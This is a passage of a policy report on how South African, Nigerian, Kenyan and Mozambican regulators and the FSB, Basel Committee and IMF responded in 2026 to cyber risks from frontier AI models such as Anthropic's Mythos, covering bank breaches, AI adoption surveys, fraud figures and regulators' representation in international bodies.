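Tshazibana said both the industry and its supervisors lacked skilled AI professionals, and worried about firms sending the Authority AI-generated material that nobody had properly checked. The Authority was hiring supervisors with more knowledge of technology. Access to Mythos would have been of limited use to the Authority in April without people to design tests and interpret the results.

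The Prudential Authority tried to put frontier models on the international agenda. In its *Response to Consultation*, it asked the FSB for more guidance on controls for highly autonomous and frontier systems, including capability assessments, thresholds for escalating problems, and "kill switches". It did not ask for supervisors to have access to restricted models or to developers' test results. Such a request would have stretched the scope of the consultation, which concerned financial institutions' use of AI, but the Authority made other suggestions that went beyond the draft.

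### The Standard Bank breach

On 23 March, two weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, Standard Bank disclosed that somebody had gained unauthorised access to some of its data. By 16 April the bank had acknowledged that the stolen data appeared to be online. *Standard Bank data breach fallout deepens* (Ndlovu, 2026) reported that the data included names, identity numbers, contact details, account numbers and, for a limited set of clients, card numbers and expiry dates. Standard Bank (2026) told clients that the intruder had not reached its transactional systems and that their funds were unaffected. Liberty, the bank's insurance subsidiary, also suffered a breach.

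The Prudential Authority said that Standard Bank had co-operated and taken the necessary remedial action, according to Business Day (2026). The bank maintained that it had met its duties to notify regulators. But the Information Regulator, which enforces South Africa's privacy law, told the technology news site ITWeb that it still needed more information from the bank and Liberty.

Most of the detail about the attack comes from the person who claimed responsibility, under the name "Rootboy". BeyondMachines' *Standard Bank and Liberty Suffer Major Data Breach Impacting 1.2TB of Records* reports Rootboy's claims to have spent more than three weeks inside the network from late February, moved through document-sharing and project-management platforms, and stolen 1.2 terabytes of data from these platforms and from databases. Rootboy was boasting on a criminal forum and had good reason to exaggerate.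 Rufaro Mafinyani, a risk adviser writing in Business Day, nevertheless repeats the three weeks and the 1.2 terabytes as fact, and calls the breach instructive because it was "ordinary", carried out with methods the industry understands.

If the three-week claim is roughly right, the bank's main failure was in detection, despite its large security staff. Three weeks is about 500 hours, roughly 25 times as long as the British institute estimates a human would need to take over its simulated network, so the intruder would have gained little from a model that worked faster than a human. Quicker patching might not have helped, because these accounts do not establish how the attacker first got in, and a patch does not stop somebody who logs in with a stolen password. The Authority's advice on detection and access controls is more relevant to this breach than its advice on N-days.

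Mafinyani argues that frontier models would make such weaknesses much more dangerous, because a single operator could search old and new systems together and repeat a successful attack at every bank that uses the same software. His evidence is weaker than his reasoning. For instance, he writes that Mythos had found tens of thousands of zero-days, but independent reviewers had confirmed far fewer even by late May. His point about repetition is still a good one, because a human intruder who spends three weeks in one bank cannot easily do the same in ten others, whereas a criminal with a capable model could run many copies of it.

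The breach is good evidence that ordinary weaknesses were enough to cause serious harm at a large South African bank in early 2026. It cannot show that these weaknesses will continue to matter more than frontier models, because criminals did not have a model like Mythos at the time. The breach was also a theft of records, while the Authority's concern about shared technology includes attacks that stop payments at several banks at once. These limits make little difference to what a bank does first, because an attacker with a frontier model would also benefit from poor monitoring and excessive access rights. Capitec's application to Anthropic was sensible, but a bank in Standard Bank's position would probably have gained more in March from noticing the intruder sooner.

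### A survey of AI in South African finance

The authorities knew more about how South African financial institutions used AI. The Financial Sector Conduct Authority and the Prudential Authority ran a voluntary survey between October and December 2024 and published the results a year later in *Artificial Intelligence in the South African Financial Sector* (2025). Moonstone's *FSCA and PA publish comprehensive study into AI use in financial sector* reports about 2,100 responses, of which 220, or 10.6 per cent, came from institutions that used AI. Only a minority of authorities worldwide collect such data.

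AI use varied widely by type of institution. According to ITWeb's *Financial sector AI sprints ahead of rules*, 52.4 per cent of banks and 50 per cent of payment providers used AI, against 14 per cent of pension funds, 10.8 per cent of investment institutions and about 8 per cent of insurers and non-bank lenders. Including banks that planned to adopt AI within a year raised the share of banks to 61.9 per cent. These two percentages match 11 and 13 banks out of 21, so the bank sample may have been very small. If it was 21, one more bank would have moved the result by almost five percentage points. Participation was voluntary, and institutions interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey also gave a small adviser the same weight as a bank with millions of customers.

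Governance was weak among the institutions that used AI. Fewer than three in ten had board-level oversight of AI and processes for validating models. Nine in ten named data privacy as an ethical priority, but only 48 per cent had ethical guidelines. Tshazibana said that in many cases no single executive was accountable for AI. These gaps make the April communication's demands on boards look ambitious, although a board can oversee cyber risk well without a policy on its institution's own use of AI.

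Almost all of this concerns deployment risk. The survey recorded who used AI and how they governed it, but could not measure a lender's exposure to somebody else's model. An insurer that used no AI in 2024 could still be an easy target for Mythos. The Financial Sector Conduct Authority told the FSB that traditional machine learning, used for tasks such as credit scoring and fraud detection, was still the dominant form of AI in South African finance. It said the daily risks were bias, decisions nobody could explain, and models that grew less accurate over time. It feared that detailed guidance on autonomous AI agents would push institutions to prepare for them before they had "got the basics right". The Prudential Authority, by contrast, had asked the FSB for more on frontier systems. The difference partly reflects their jobs, since customers complain to a conduct regulator about refused loans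 and rejected claims.

### The request for comment of December 2026

In May, Tshazibana expected the authorities to publish a discussion paper on regulating AI early in the second half of 2026 and to settle the regulatory arrangements by about early 2027. *FSCA Holds Off on AI Rules Until Global Standards Body Reports* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in September that the FSCA was waiting for the FSB's principles, which would inform the paper. The two authorities and the South African Reserve Bank did not issue *Governance and regulatory considerations for AI in the South African financial sector* until 1 December, with comments due by 26 February 2027. South Africa could have written rules for its own banks without the FSB, but waiting was probably reasonable for regulators short of specialists.

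The regulators propose no rules in the paper. They ask, among other things, whether to sort AI systems into high, medium and low risk, and who inside an institution should answer for them. According to *SA Regulators Probe AI Vendor Concentration Risks in Finance*, a summary on the news aggregator Head Topics, they also ask what would happen if many institutions came to rely on the same model, vendor or source of data, and whether existing outsourcing rules are adequate. They raise the idea of a category of "systemically important" AI providers, similar to the one for banks that face stricter supervision because their failure could damage the whole financial system.

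South Africans have already experienced this kind of failure without any AI or attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted every channel Capitec used to serve its customers, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Regulator Warns AI Poses Cyber and Stability Risks*. The danger may be greater for smaller institutions. Head Topics reports that the regulators believe most AI users outside the largest banks depend entirely on outside vendors for important functions, and may need tougher governance because they cannot see how their models work. Tougher governance would strain the institutions with the fewest staff, and it is hard to reconcile with both authorities' calls for expectations that fit an institution's size.

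Designating a foreign developer as systemically important would be easier than supervising it. The authorities can threaten a South African bank's licence, but an American company that sells AI over the internet may have no such licence to lose. The Financial Sector Conduct Authority told the FSB that local regulators may have "very limited visibility or reach" over systems built and hosted abroad. Regulators can more easily act through the banks. The Prudential Authority suggested that contracts with AI providers should include audit rights, clear ownership of data and a fallback if the service stops, and that firms should consider how they would switch providers. A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small lender will probably have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

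In June, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 because of an order from the US government, and even a good contract would not have kept it running. The Financial Sector Conduct Authority had this kind of problem in mind when it told the FSB that most frontier models come from a handful of jurisdictions, which raises a question of sovereignty as well as commercial dependence for regulators in emerging economies. A bank can prepare for such an order by keeping a second model ready, but the US government could stop both models if they come from American companies.

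## Nigeria, Kenya and Mozambique: central banks and AI-driven cyber risk

South Africa's Prudential Authority specifically named frontier AI when it wrote to its institutions. The central banks of Nigeria, Kenya and Mozambique also addressed cyber risk or AI in 2026, but mostly because of problems that existed before Anthropic's Mythos model. Nigeria issued its main measures before Anthropic announced the model.

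| Measure | Date | Status | Place of AI in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria: standard for automated money-laundering controls | 10 March 2026 | Binding, with full compliance due in 2027 and 2028 | An optional tool for detecting crime |
| Nigeria: cybersecurity self-assessment | 30 March 2026 | Binding, with answers due in April and May | The order does not mention it |
| Mozambique: governor's call for regulation | June 2026 | Statement | The main subject |
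| Kenya: revised prudential and risk guidelines | September 2026 | Draft, open for comment | One of several topics |
| Kenya: national AI-cyber framework | Around the start of December 2026 | Committee recommendation | The main subject, chiefly deepfakes and impersonation |

### Nigeria's cybersecurity self-assessment

Eight days before the Mythos announcement, the Central Bank of Nigeria ordered the institutions it supervises to complete a cybersecurity questionnaire. Its letter, *Deployment Of Cybersecurity Self-Assessment Tool (CSAT)* (2026), went to commercial banks, microfinance banks, payment companies, finance companies and development lenders. The questionnaire covers governance, risk management, controls on technology and outside suppliers, incident response, and the ability to keep operating through a disruption. According to Channels TV's *CBN sets tough timeline for banks on cybersecurity*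 (2026), commercial banks had three weeks to reply and all other institutions had five, so the deadlines were 20 April and 4 May if counted from the date of the letter.

An institution that submits false, misleading or inaccurate answers commits a regulatory breach and faces sanctions under Nigeria's banking law. The letter sets no penalty for weak security itself, which gives institutions less reason to hide it. The central bank also said it would check the answers through off-site reviews and meetings. These checks matter because a bank can easily overstate how well it would respond to an attack it has never faced.

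The answers had to describe each institution's position on 31 December 2025, so a bank that filed on 20 April, almost two weeks after the Mythos announcement, was still reporting on defences it had built before the announcement. The central bank could still use the answers. For example, if they identify suppliers, it could see which microfinance banks rent the same core software and warn all of them on the day the supplier issues an urgent patch. South Africa's Prudential Authority was worried about this kind of shared exposure.

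### The money-laundering standard and its June deadline

A circular of 10 March introduced a standard for software that detects money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation. In the weeks before 10 June, Nigerian newspapers described it as a new cybersecurity standard and reported that financial institutions were struggling to meet the deadline. Vanguard cited the circular but called the standard a "cyber-security baseline", and Enengedi did the same in *Nigerian Banks Under Pressure to Meet CBN's June 2026 Deadline*.

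The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Issuance of Baseline Standards for Automated Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Solution* (2026) requires an institution's system to help verify customers, screen them against sanctions lists, monitor their transactions, and support the staff who investigate and report suspicious ones. Cybersecurity is a supporting requirement. The institution must encrypt the system's data, limit which employees can use it, and decide how quickly it must recover after a failure. For general security, the standard refers institutions to a separate cybersecurity framework.

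Institutions only had to submit a plan by 10 June, so the deadline was also less severe than the reports implied. According to the law firm Templars, commercial banks have until 10 September 2027 to comply fully, and other institutions have until 10 March 2028.

In its guidance note of 31 March, *Implementation of the Baseline Standards for Automated AML/CFT/CPF Solutions* (2026), the Central Bank of Nigeria said it did not require AI and would accept systems based on fixed rules. An institution that does use AI must have its models independently validated at least once a year, including for accuracy, bias and deterioration over time. It may let software close alerts without human review only in clearly low-risk cases, and must notify the central bank if it does. These are fairly detailed rules on deployment risk, at a time when South Africa's authorities were still preparing a discussion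 paper on AI.

The standard could still limit the damage from an attack made possible by a frontier model. It requires institutions to monitor electronic payments for fraud in real or near-real time. A thief who breaks into a bank with an AI-written exploit still has to move the money out, and the monitoring may catch the transfer however the thief got in. *CBN deploys cybersecurity tool to safeguard financial sector from hackers* (Ojoko, 2026) describes a separate circular of 12 March that supports this by requiring institutions to keep a temporary watch-list of customers' Bank Verification Numbers, which identify people across the banking system. A number linked to a suspected fraud can stay on the list for up to 24 hours while the bank contacts its owner. Neither measure would stop an attacker trying to copy data or shut down a system.

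Small institutions had the most trouble with the June plan. Seun Runsewe, a cybersecurity specialist, told Vanguard that most of Nigeria's roughly 900 microfinance banks and more than 100 finance houses have no chief information security officer, and that many were "starting from near zero". Vanguard gave no count and relied on Runsewe's judgment and unnamed industry sources. Enengedi's article draws on the same reporting, so it does not independently confirm the claim. The claim is still plausible. The standard lets small lenders use simpler systems than large banks but does not exempt them.

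The shortage probably mattered even more for the self-assessment. The central bank planned to send the login details for its questionnaire to each institution's chief information security officer and "other relevant officials". A lender without such an officer had five weeks to find someone else who could answer technical questions accurately, and it risked sanctions for wrong answers.

Runsewe also warned that one poorly equipped microfinance bank is "a door" into the rest of the system, because all institutions share the same payment and identity networks. This slightly overstates the danger, since an intruder who breaks into a small bank gains only that bank's permissions on the network, not control of it. But if the bank can send payments, the intruder may be able to send fraudulent ones to accounts elsewhere.

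### Kenya's survey and draft guidelines

The Central Bank of Kenya had started by surveying banks, microfinance banks, credit bureaus and digital lenders in March 2025. Its *Survey on Artificial Intelligence in the Banking Sector* reports that half of the 125 respondents had adopted AI by the end of 2024. The rate was 66 per cent among commercial banks, 57 per cent among microfinance banks and 43 per cent among digital lenders, while none of the three credit bureaus had adopted it. The commercial bank rate was higher than the 52.4 per cent in South Africa's survey of the same period.

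Kenyan institutions used AI most often for assessing credit risk (65 per cent) and for cybersecurity (54 per cent), with fraud management fifth at 40 per cent. These are presumably shares of the institutions that had adopted AI, since only half of all respondents had. Only 41 per cent of adopters had a policy on AI, and 52 per cent named a shortage of skilled staff as a risk. Like South Africa's survey, this one covered the risks of deploying AI.

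Ninety-three per cent of the institutions recommended that the Central Bank of Kenya (CBK) issue guidance on AI. Business Today, a Kenyan news site, reported in *CBK sets new tone for responsible AI* that the bank was finalising a guidance note, the first of its kind for the country's financial sector. In September 2026 the CBK published draft prudential guidelines, risk management guidelines and guidance notes for public comment. RegAlert's regulatory document tracker, *Capital & Prudential regulation in Kenya*, dates the risk management draft to 10 September.

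According to the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, the drafts cover AI, cybersecurity and outside technology providers. They could still do little to address frontier risk if their sections on AI deal only with systems that banks install themselves and their sections on cybersecurity cover only attacks by humans. The comment period gave Kenyan banks a chance to ask for more on frontier risk, much as South Africa's Prudential Authority had asked the Financial Stability Board for guidance on frontier systems.

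The Central Bank of Kenya's *Guidance Note On Cybersecurity For The Banking Sector* (2017) makes banks' boards and senior managers responsible for a cybersecurity strategy. It also requires staff training, checks on third parties, and immediate and quarterly incident reports. In June 2025 the Central Bank of Kenya (2025) published a survey of how far banks had adopted the note. The note is old, but its main duties apply whether a person or an AI model finds a security flaw. However, its reviews and quarterly reports suit slower attacks than the ones that worried South African supervisors.

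In September 2025 the Central Bank of Kenya also announced a cybersecurity operations centre for the banking sector. Radio Generation's *CBK unveils cybersecurity operations centre to safeguard banking sector* (2025) describes it as equipped to provide threat intelligence, incident response, digital forensics and investigations. A small bank that cannot afford its own specialists may gain more from such a centre than from another guideline. If the centre learned of an N-day in widely used banking software, it could tell fifty institutions what to do instead of leaving each to work it out.

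Kenya's central bank was cautious about using advanced AI itself. Its director of research, Robert Mudida, told reporters that it was exploring AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for areas such as payments. He said they offered great opportunities and "great dangers, so we are going slowly". The bank was considering more than 300 possible uses of AI, and its researchers already used AI in economic forecasting, but the only trial allAfrica reports is of a chatbot. The bank's staff may learn from such work how AI systems fail, but they would not learn from it whether a restricted model could break into a Kenyan bank.

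### Proposals from Nairobi and Maputo

Around the start of December 2026, a committee led by Kenya's ICT ministry proposed an Integrated National AI-Cyber Resilience Framework. iAfrica reports that it would cover deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and the impersonation of public officials, all of which criminals can produce with ordinary models. The committee also recommended security audits of critical infrastructure and national exercises in responding to attacks, which are closer to the danger that Mythos posed. The ministry gave no timeline. iAfrica also reports that William Kabogo, the cabinet secretary for ICT, has cited a proposed Artificial Intelligence Bill that would create an AI commissioner.

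The committee published its proposals while the government was investigating a possible breach of eCitizen, the portal for more than 24,000 public services. The ministry did not link the proposals to the incident. Hackers claimed to have stolen about 740 gigabytes of data, including identity documents and source code, though they may have exaggerated. If they did take the source code, they could use an AI model to search it for flaws, as Anthropic's researchers did with open-source programs.

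Rogério Zandamela, the governor of the Bank of Mozambique, called in June for regulation of AI in the financial system (Whitehead, 2026, *Bank of Mozambique Governor Calls for Regulation of AI*). The call came two months after the Mythos announcement, but it may have been prompted by other concerns, such as unfair lending, and it does not require banks to do anything.

These measures are weak evidence that wealthy countries shut African regulators out. Nigeria acted before Mythos appeared, and Kenya's central bank was responding to requests from its own banks. But the measures gave supervisors no way to test a frontier model, which would have required help from abroad.

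### Recorded losses and INTERPOL's 55 per cent

Officials and companies often justify action on AI with a figure from INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026). In a statement of 3 August, INTERPOL (2026) said that AI was enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa. INTERPOL surveyed 36 African member countries, so ITWeb Africa's *AI transforms Africa’s cybercrime economy* is more precise in applying the figure to crimes those countries reported in 2025. The figure excludes unreported crimes, which are probably numerous.

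The headline of Nairametrics' *AI now drives most cybercrime in Africa as losses hit $484 million* (2026) goes further than INTERPOL did. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to correct an email's grammar and one who clones an executive's voice have both used AI, but the first could have committed the crime without it. Police may also have trouble recognising when AI has been used. Help Net Security's *INTERPOL flags AI as the new engine of African cybercrime* (2026) reports that law enforcement agencies lack the specialists and forensic tools to investigate deepfakes and other AI-assisted attacks. In the survey, 92 per cent of agencies named a lack of technical expertise as the main barrier to adopting AI tools themselves. They could therefore have missed AI in some cases and assumed it in others, so the 55 per cent is best read as a police estimate.

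Reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and the number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. The average loss was about $5,500 per victim in both years, so almost all of the increase came from the larger number of victims. AI could explain this, since it lets criminals send convincing messages to more people. Better recording could also explain it, and INTERPOL cautioned that inconsistent national reporting made a comprehensive total difficult to establish.

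Africa's true losses from cybercrime are probably much higher. Nairametrics reports that the FBI recorded more than $893 million in US losses from AI-related crime in 2025. That is nearly twice the African total for all cybercrime. Americans have more money to steal, but a gap this large also suggests that many African losses are never reported to the police.

Bamba (2026), in *AI used in 55% of reported cybercrimes in Africa*, points out that INTERPOL did not rank countries. A ranking exists for ransomware (attacks that lock an organisation's files and demand payment), but it is hard to trust. South Africa accounted for 92 per cent of the African ransomware detections recorded by the security company TrendAI. A security company can detect attacks only where customers have installed its products, so part of this share may reflect where those customers are.

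Kenya's figures come from its central bank and are narrower. The Standard reports that banks lost 1.9 billion shillings (roughly $15 million) to fraud in 2025, 19.4 per cent more than in 2024. Timothy Wafula, a deputy director at the central bank, put losses from mobile-money fraud at 1.09 billion shillings between January and November 2026, up 15.9 per cent on the same period of 2025. Some of this growth may reflect wider use, since the number of active mobile-money customers rose by about 20 per cent during 2025, to 44.4 million. Neither loss figure shows how much of the fraud involved AI.

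### Fraud, staffing and the case for frontier risk

The recorded losses support regulators who would deal with ordinary fraud first. OCCRP's *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million* attributes the rise mainly to AI-assisted scams, stolen login details and automated attempts to manipulate people. Wafula warned that a compromised SIM card or password could expose a customer's "wider financial life", because mobile wallets now connect to bank accounts, loans and investments. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades a phone company to move the victim's number to a new card, then receives the codes that unlock the victim's accounts. This doesn't require a software flaw, so it would still work against a bank that had used Mythos to fix every flaw in its code.

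The remedies are also fairly simple. Wafula asked phone companies to check identities more carefully when they replace SIM cards and to share fraud alerts with financial institutions. Nairametrics quotes INTERPOL's complaint that cross-border cooperation between banks, phone companies and police remains "slow and bureaucratic". Ordinary AI can also help. iAfrica reports that Peter Ndegwa, chief executive of Safaricom, which runs the mobile-money service M-Pesa, told a company summit that AI lets the company prevent 94 per cent of attempted fraud in real time. The percentage is hard to verify because a company can count only the attempts it learns about, but even a much lower rate would be useful.

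People who think frontier models change the priorities, including the South African risk adviser Rufaro Mafinyani, can answer that past losses reflect only the crimes that criminals were able to commit. Few skilled attackers would have spent weeks breaking into a small Nigerian lender, because there was too little to steal. A model that does the work cheaply makes small targets worth attacking. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could take over small, weakly defended networks once inside, and many of these lenders probably have such networks. A successful attack on a shared platform would be worse. M-Pesa processes about 150 million transactions a day, and most of the harm from a long interruption would not appear in fraud statistics.

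The strength of this answer depends on a probability that nobody knows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a payment platform loses 1 billion shillings a year to fraud and that one successful attack on its software would cost 20 billion. If the chance of such an attack is 1 per cent a year, the expected loss is 200 million shillings, and fraud is the larger problem. If frontier models raise the chance to 10 per cent, the expected loss is 2 billion, and the attack becomes the larger problem. The two are equal at 5 per cent. Neither INTERPOL's figures nor the Kenyan central bank's can show which probability is right, because they include no attack of this kind. A sensible budget would also depend on how much of each loss the spending could prevent.

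For a small lender, fraud controls and a competent head of security still seem the better first investment. Even if fears about frontier models are entirely justified, the lender needs someone to install patches and notice intruders. The case for prioritising frontier AI risk is much stronger for Safaricom and the operators of national payment systems, which already have specialists and whose failure would affect millions of people.

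The main competition is for skilled people's time, and regulators add to the demands on it. A Nigerian microfinance bank had to complete the cybersecurity questionnaire by 4 May and the anti-money-laundering plan by 10 June. If Runsewe is right, it probably had no security chief to work on either.

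## The Financial Stability Board and the IMF: who is briefed and who is represented

The central banks of South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Mozambique can set rules for their own banks, but none of them appears to have tested a frontier model. They needed information from abroad, which central banks usually get through international financial bodies. The two most important here are the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the main global standards for supervising banks. South Africa is the only African member of either. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which African countries belong to directly, also took up frontier AI risk.

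### The April meetings and the request for a briefing

Finance ministers and central bankers attended the IMF and World Bank spring meetings about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos. Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the model as a frequent topic there. FSB representatives discussed it the same week, amid concern that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had so little access to it. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB committee that monitors risks, said the FSB would share what it had "so that everybody is working with the right information".

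Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, told an audience in New York that Anthropic "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber-risk world open". He then asked the company to present the model to FSB members. According to Retail Banker International, the Financial Times reported on 18 May that Anthropic had agreed. Two days later, an FSB official said the body welcomed contact with AI developers in general (Figueiredo and Gerace, 2026, *Global banking watchdog wants broad AI sector engagement*).

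Neither the FSB nor Anthropic appears to have confirmed publicly that the briefing took place, and there is no public list of attendees. It could conveniently have been held when the FSB's members met in London on 1 June. In its summary of that meeting, the FSB (2026) said that powerful frontier models had concerned regulators and might sharply increase cyber risks, and that rushed patching could add to the problems. The summary does not mention Anthropic, but this is weak evidence against a briefing, because a discussion of unpatched flaws in the financial system would probably have been confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot establish from the public record whether South Africa's two representatives were briefed.

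Bailey had no privileged access to Mythos when he made his request, but he chaired the FSB, a body that Anthropic had good reason to take seriously. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) reports that at the end of May he said British banks had still not arranged to use Mythos. He also argued that the spillovers from this kind of cyber risk were too large for separate national approaches. An FSB seat without the chair was less useful. India has three representatives on the FSB, yet *Banking sector buckles up to tackle rising cybersecurity risks from Mythos* (Das and Panda, 2026) reports that most Indian institutions lacked Mythos in May, even for defensive testing in an isolated environment.

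### From sound practices to model release

The FSB's main publication on AI in 2026 dealt with deployment risk. On 10 June it opened a consultation on 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions that adopt AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) explains that they cover governance across the organisation and the management of AI systems from development to use. The first four are meant to help a board decide whether to adopt a technology and at what scale. A bank could follow all 12 practices and still run old software that a frontier model could break into.

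The FSB says the practices are not an international standard, but Linklaters, in *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* (2026), expects supervisors may come to use them to judge compliance with existing obligations. The practices had some influence in South Africa before they were final, because the Financial Sector Conduct Authority delayed its discussion paper to wait for them. Countries outside the FSB may also borrow from the text, although they had less say in it.

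As an FSB member, South Africa could comment on the practices during drafting. Ho Hern Shin, an official of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, led the FSB's work on AI. South African organisations could also respond to the public consultation, which was open to anyone. The FSB lists responses from the Association for Savings and Investment in South Africa, an industry body, and the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of regulators mostly from developing countries. The consultation closed after six weeks, which is not long for a regulator with few AI specialists.

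In a letter of 28 August to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, Bailey wrote that frontier AI might change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk". He was especially worried about services that many firms buy from a few suppliers, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* calls the focus on AI a departure from his previous two letters. In his April letter, he had picked out sovereign bonds, asset valuations and private credit for closer monitoring.

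Bailey asked financial firms to make sure they could respond to and recover from attacks. Any supervisor can pursue this with its own banks. He also asked authorities to support safe and responsible release of models "on a global basis". Few African authorities can do much about that. Zambia, for example, has no developers of these models within reach of its laws, unlike the United States and China. Bailey also wrote that the risks "will not respect national borders" (quoted in Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). If he is right, countries without developers have a strong interest in what the others decide about release.

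By November the FSB had published the final version of its practices. Its web page *Cyber Resilience* still gives their number as 12.

### Who belongs to the FSB and the Basel Committee

The FSB includes authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international institutions such as the IMF and the World Bank. South Africa has two representatives, Lesetja Kganyago, governor of the South African Reserve Bank, and Duncan Pieterse, head of the National Treasury. The United States, Britain, China, India and Brazil have three each. The FSB also includes places outside the G20 that have large financial centres, such as Singapore, Hong Kong and Switzerland. Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya are not members.

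South Africans have had influence at the FSB. BusinessLIVE's *Lesetja Kganyago named to steer reform of global finance* (2017) reported that Kganyago would chair the FSB committee overseeing how members carried out agreed reforms. More recently, South Africa has sat on the steering committee. But the FSB's *Organisation Chart* (2025) shows officials from Canada, the United States, Japan and Switzerland heading the four standing committees, including the one that would normally assess a new threat like Mythos, the committee on vulnerabilities.

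The Basel Committee has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. South Africa joined in 2009, when the committee expanded to include all the G20 countries. The committee's *Charter* says that it will give "due regard" to how much a country's banking sector matters to international financial stability when it accepts new members. The committee decides by consensus, so the South African Reserve Bank can in principle delay a standard that it thinks unworkable. The committee's decisions have no legal force, but it expects members to write them into their own rules.

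The membership criterion makes sense for the crises the committee was designed to prevent, because a failing bank in New York can bring down banks elsewhere in a way that one in Lusaka almost certainly cannot. But frontier AI can put a Zambian bank out of operation if somebody uses an American company's model to attack software that banks everywhere have installed. Zambia therefore has a lot at stake in how the committee responds, but its banking sector is too small to give it a claim to a seat.

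Both bodies have ways to consult countries that are not members:

| Body | African participants | Role |
|---|---|---|
| FSB | South Africa | Full member |
| FSB group for Sub-Saharan Africa (2023 list) | Angola, Botswana, Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius, Namibia, Nigeria, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda, Zambia, and the central banks of the West and Central African currency unions | Exchanging views |
| FSB group for the Middle East and North Africa | Egypt, Morocco and Tunisia, among others | Exchanging views |
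| Basel Committee | South Africa | Full member |
| Basel Consultative Group | Angola, Ghana, Mauritius, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Africa, Tunisia, the Central Bank of West African States, and the Association of African Central Banks | Early discussion of new proposals |

Nigeria's central bank therefore takes part in consultative groups of both the FSB and the IMF. Kenya's takes part only in the FSB group, and Mozambique's is named in neither, although regional associations of central banks may represent it. Counting the 14 member countries of the two currency unions, the Sub-Saharan group reaches about 25 countries, roughly half of those in Africa.

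The Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance* names Denzel Bostander of the South African Reserve Bank as co-chair of the Consultative Group. No African official co-chairs any of the three groups that assess risks, coordinate supervision and draft standards. The Consultative Group is still useful because it can discuss a proposal before the committee settles its position. The committee also helps run regional meetings for senior supervisors. Fundi Tshazibana, head of South Africa's Prudential Authority, helped open one in Cape Town in January 2025. Committee members could use such meetings to share what they know about frontier models, if they were willing.

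### What the regional groups discussed

The FSB has six regional consultative groups, including one for Sub-Saharan Africa. The groups let members and non-members exchange views on financial vulnerabilities and on initiatives to promote stability (FSB, 2019). Each typically meets twice a year. A central bank can use the meetings to warn the FSB about a problem at home, or to ask how a proposal would affect countries with small banking systems. But the groups do not adopt the FSB's policies, and taking part in them does not entitle a central bank to attend a developer's briefing to FSB members.

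Their timetable also suits slow-moving risks better than software flaws. The Sub-Saharan group discussed the use of AI in finance when it met in Zanzibar in February 2026, before Anthropic had announced Mythos. It next met in Mauritius on 16 and 17 July, after the US government had suspended and restored two of Mythos Preview's successors.

The topics that the FSB published for the Mauritius meeting include financial vulnerabilities, cross-border payments, stablecoins (digital tokens whose value is tied to a currency) and extreme weather, but not AI or cyber risk. The list is not exhaustive, and officials could have raised Mythos under "global and regional financial vulnerabilities". They also discussed the FSB's priorities for the year, which included the AI practices. But if frontier models did come up, the FSB did not consider them important enough to list, three months after Macklem had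 promised to share information with everybody.

The group for the Middle East and North Africa met online on 30 April, when Mythos was still new. Egypt's central bank governor co-chaired the meeting with his Turkish counterpart. The FSB notice mentions global and regional vulnerabilities and the FSB's work for 2026, but again nothing specific about AI.

Kganyago and Denny Kalyalya, the governor of the Bank of Zambia, co-chaired both Sub-Saharan meetings and presumably had a say in what the group discussed, so the agenda can't be blamed only on wealthy countries. Droughts and expensive cross-border payments are harming the region now, so it was reasonable to discuss them. The FSB's priorities may also have influenced the agenda. In August it appointed the governor of the Saudi central bank to advise on making better use of the regional groups. The FSB announcement gives crypto-assets, stablecoins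 and cross-border payments as examples of work that depends on understanding countries outside its membership. Frontier AI would have been an obvious addition, since attackers can practise on weakly defended banks anywhere.

The Sub-Saharan group met again later in the year in Maseru, Lesotho. The FSB lists that meeting on its cyber resilience web page, so cyber risk was probably on the agenda this time.

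### South Africa, the African Union and the G20

The FSB reports to the G20, and the country that holds the G20 presidency can ask it for work. During its 2025 presidency, South Africa requested a report on how authorities monitor the adoption of AI in finance, according to InfoCom's *Οι ρυθμιστές κρούουν τον κώδωνα του κινδύνου για την ΤΝ στις τράπεζες* (2025), an article in the Greek technology press. The FSB surveyed its members and found that such monitoring was still at a very early stage. It also warned that many institutions were coming to depend on the same few models and suppliers, and recommended indicators that national authorities could use to track this dependence.

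This is a clear example of an African government setting the agenda on AI. The report covered AI that banks adopt, not outside attacks, but its discussion of shared suppliers already contained much of what Bailey wrote a year later. The United States then took over the presidency and requested the 12 sound practices.

President Donald Trump had said in November 2025 that the United States would not invite South Africa to the G20 summit it was to host in 2026. South Africa kept its place on the FSB. Kganyago was co-chairing the regional group in July, and he and Pieterse were still on the membership list in September. The dispute could have mattered more at the G20. Bailey sent his August letter to the ministers and governors before they met in Asheville, North Carolina. A country shut out of those meetings could read the letter, which the FSB published, but could not join the discussion of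 what to do about it or help decide what the FSB should work on next.

The African Union has been a member of the G20 since 2023. In discussions among ministers and leaders, it can speak for countries that the FSB reaches only through consultation or not at all. The African Union is not a member of the FSB, although the European Commission and the European Central Bank are. This is partly because the European Central Bank supervises large banks directly, while the African Union supervises none. To use its G20 seat to address frontier AI risk, the Union would have to rely on African central banks for technical knowledge, and most of them had little information about frontier models.

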